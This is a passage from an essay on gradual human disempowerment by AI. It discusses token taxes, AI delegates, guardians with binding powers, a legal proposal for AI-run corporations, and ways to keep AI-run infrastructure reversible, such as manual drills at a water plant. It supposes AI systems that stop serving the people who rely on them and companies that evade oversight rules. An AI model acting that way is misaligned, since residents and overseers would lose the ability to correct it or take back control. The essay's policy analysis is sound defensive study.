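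A token tax could weaken protection of the commons. A government that receives a tenth of every AI bill loses revenue whenever it restricts data centres to protect a river. Southaven already has a small version of this problem with xAI. A government could reduce this conflict of interest by saving most of the revenue and funding public services from other taxes, as Norway does with its oil income.

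### Guardians and human control

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests while keeping up with other AI systems. For a few dollars, a delegate might read every permit application for projects upstream of a town. Residents would then have less need to raise money for a lawyer, which they often fail to do because each can leave the others to pay. But polluters would have their own AI advocates, and even excellent arguments from the residents' delegate wouldn't reduce pollution if nobody had to act on them.

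Existing guardians have the same weakness. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales can criticise a project but can't stop it. A guardian dealing with AI-run institutions would need a power that works without embarrassing anyone, such as the right to withhold a water permit or close a plant that breaks its limits. People would also need a way to replace a guardian that served them badly.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for corporations run by AI systems, is more optimistic about ordinary politics. It argues that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI even if these corporations come to control much of the economy. It also suggests that taxes may reduce the work AI systems do less than the work people do, because AI systems may not value leisure. A clear legal identity for an AI-run company could help a polluted town sue it. But the proposal assumes that votes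 will continue to control what governments do, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

Laws could require human approval for certain decisions or limit what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to evade them as the cost of obeying rises. This objection is weaker for rules that cover only a few decisions about a commons, because they cost little to follow. For example, a person could review a chemical plant's discharge limits once a year and refuse to renew the permit if residents had fallen ill.

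Sahoo recommends protected budgets for preventing slow harms, so that governments can't spend all the money on more visible crises. Sahoo's prediction that people would lose control within a few decades comes from a simulation and deserves little weight. But protected budgets would be useful under human governments too.

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but institutions can still make a loss of control easier to reverse. A town with an AI-run water treatment plant could pay for its own water tests, train engineers to run the plant by hand, and hold regular drills without the software. These precautions would waste some money if the AI system worked well. If it stopped serving the town, residents could find out and take back control of the plant.
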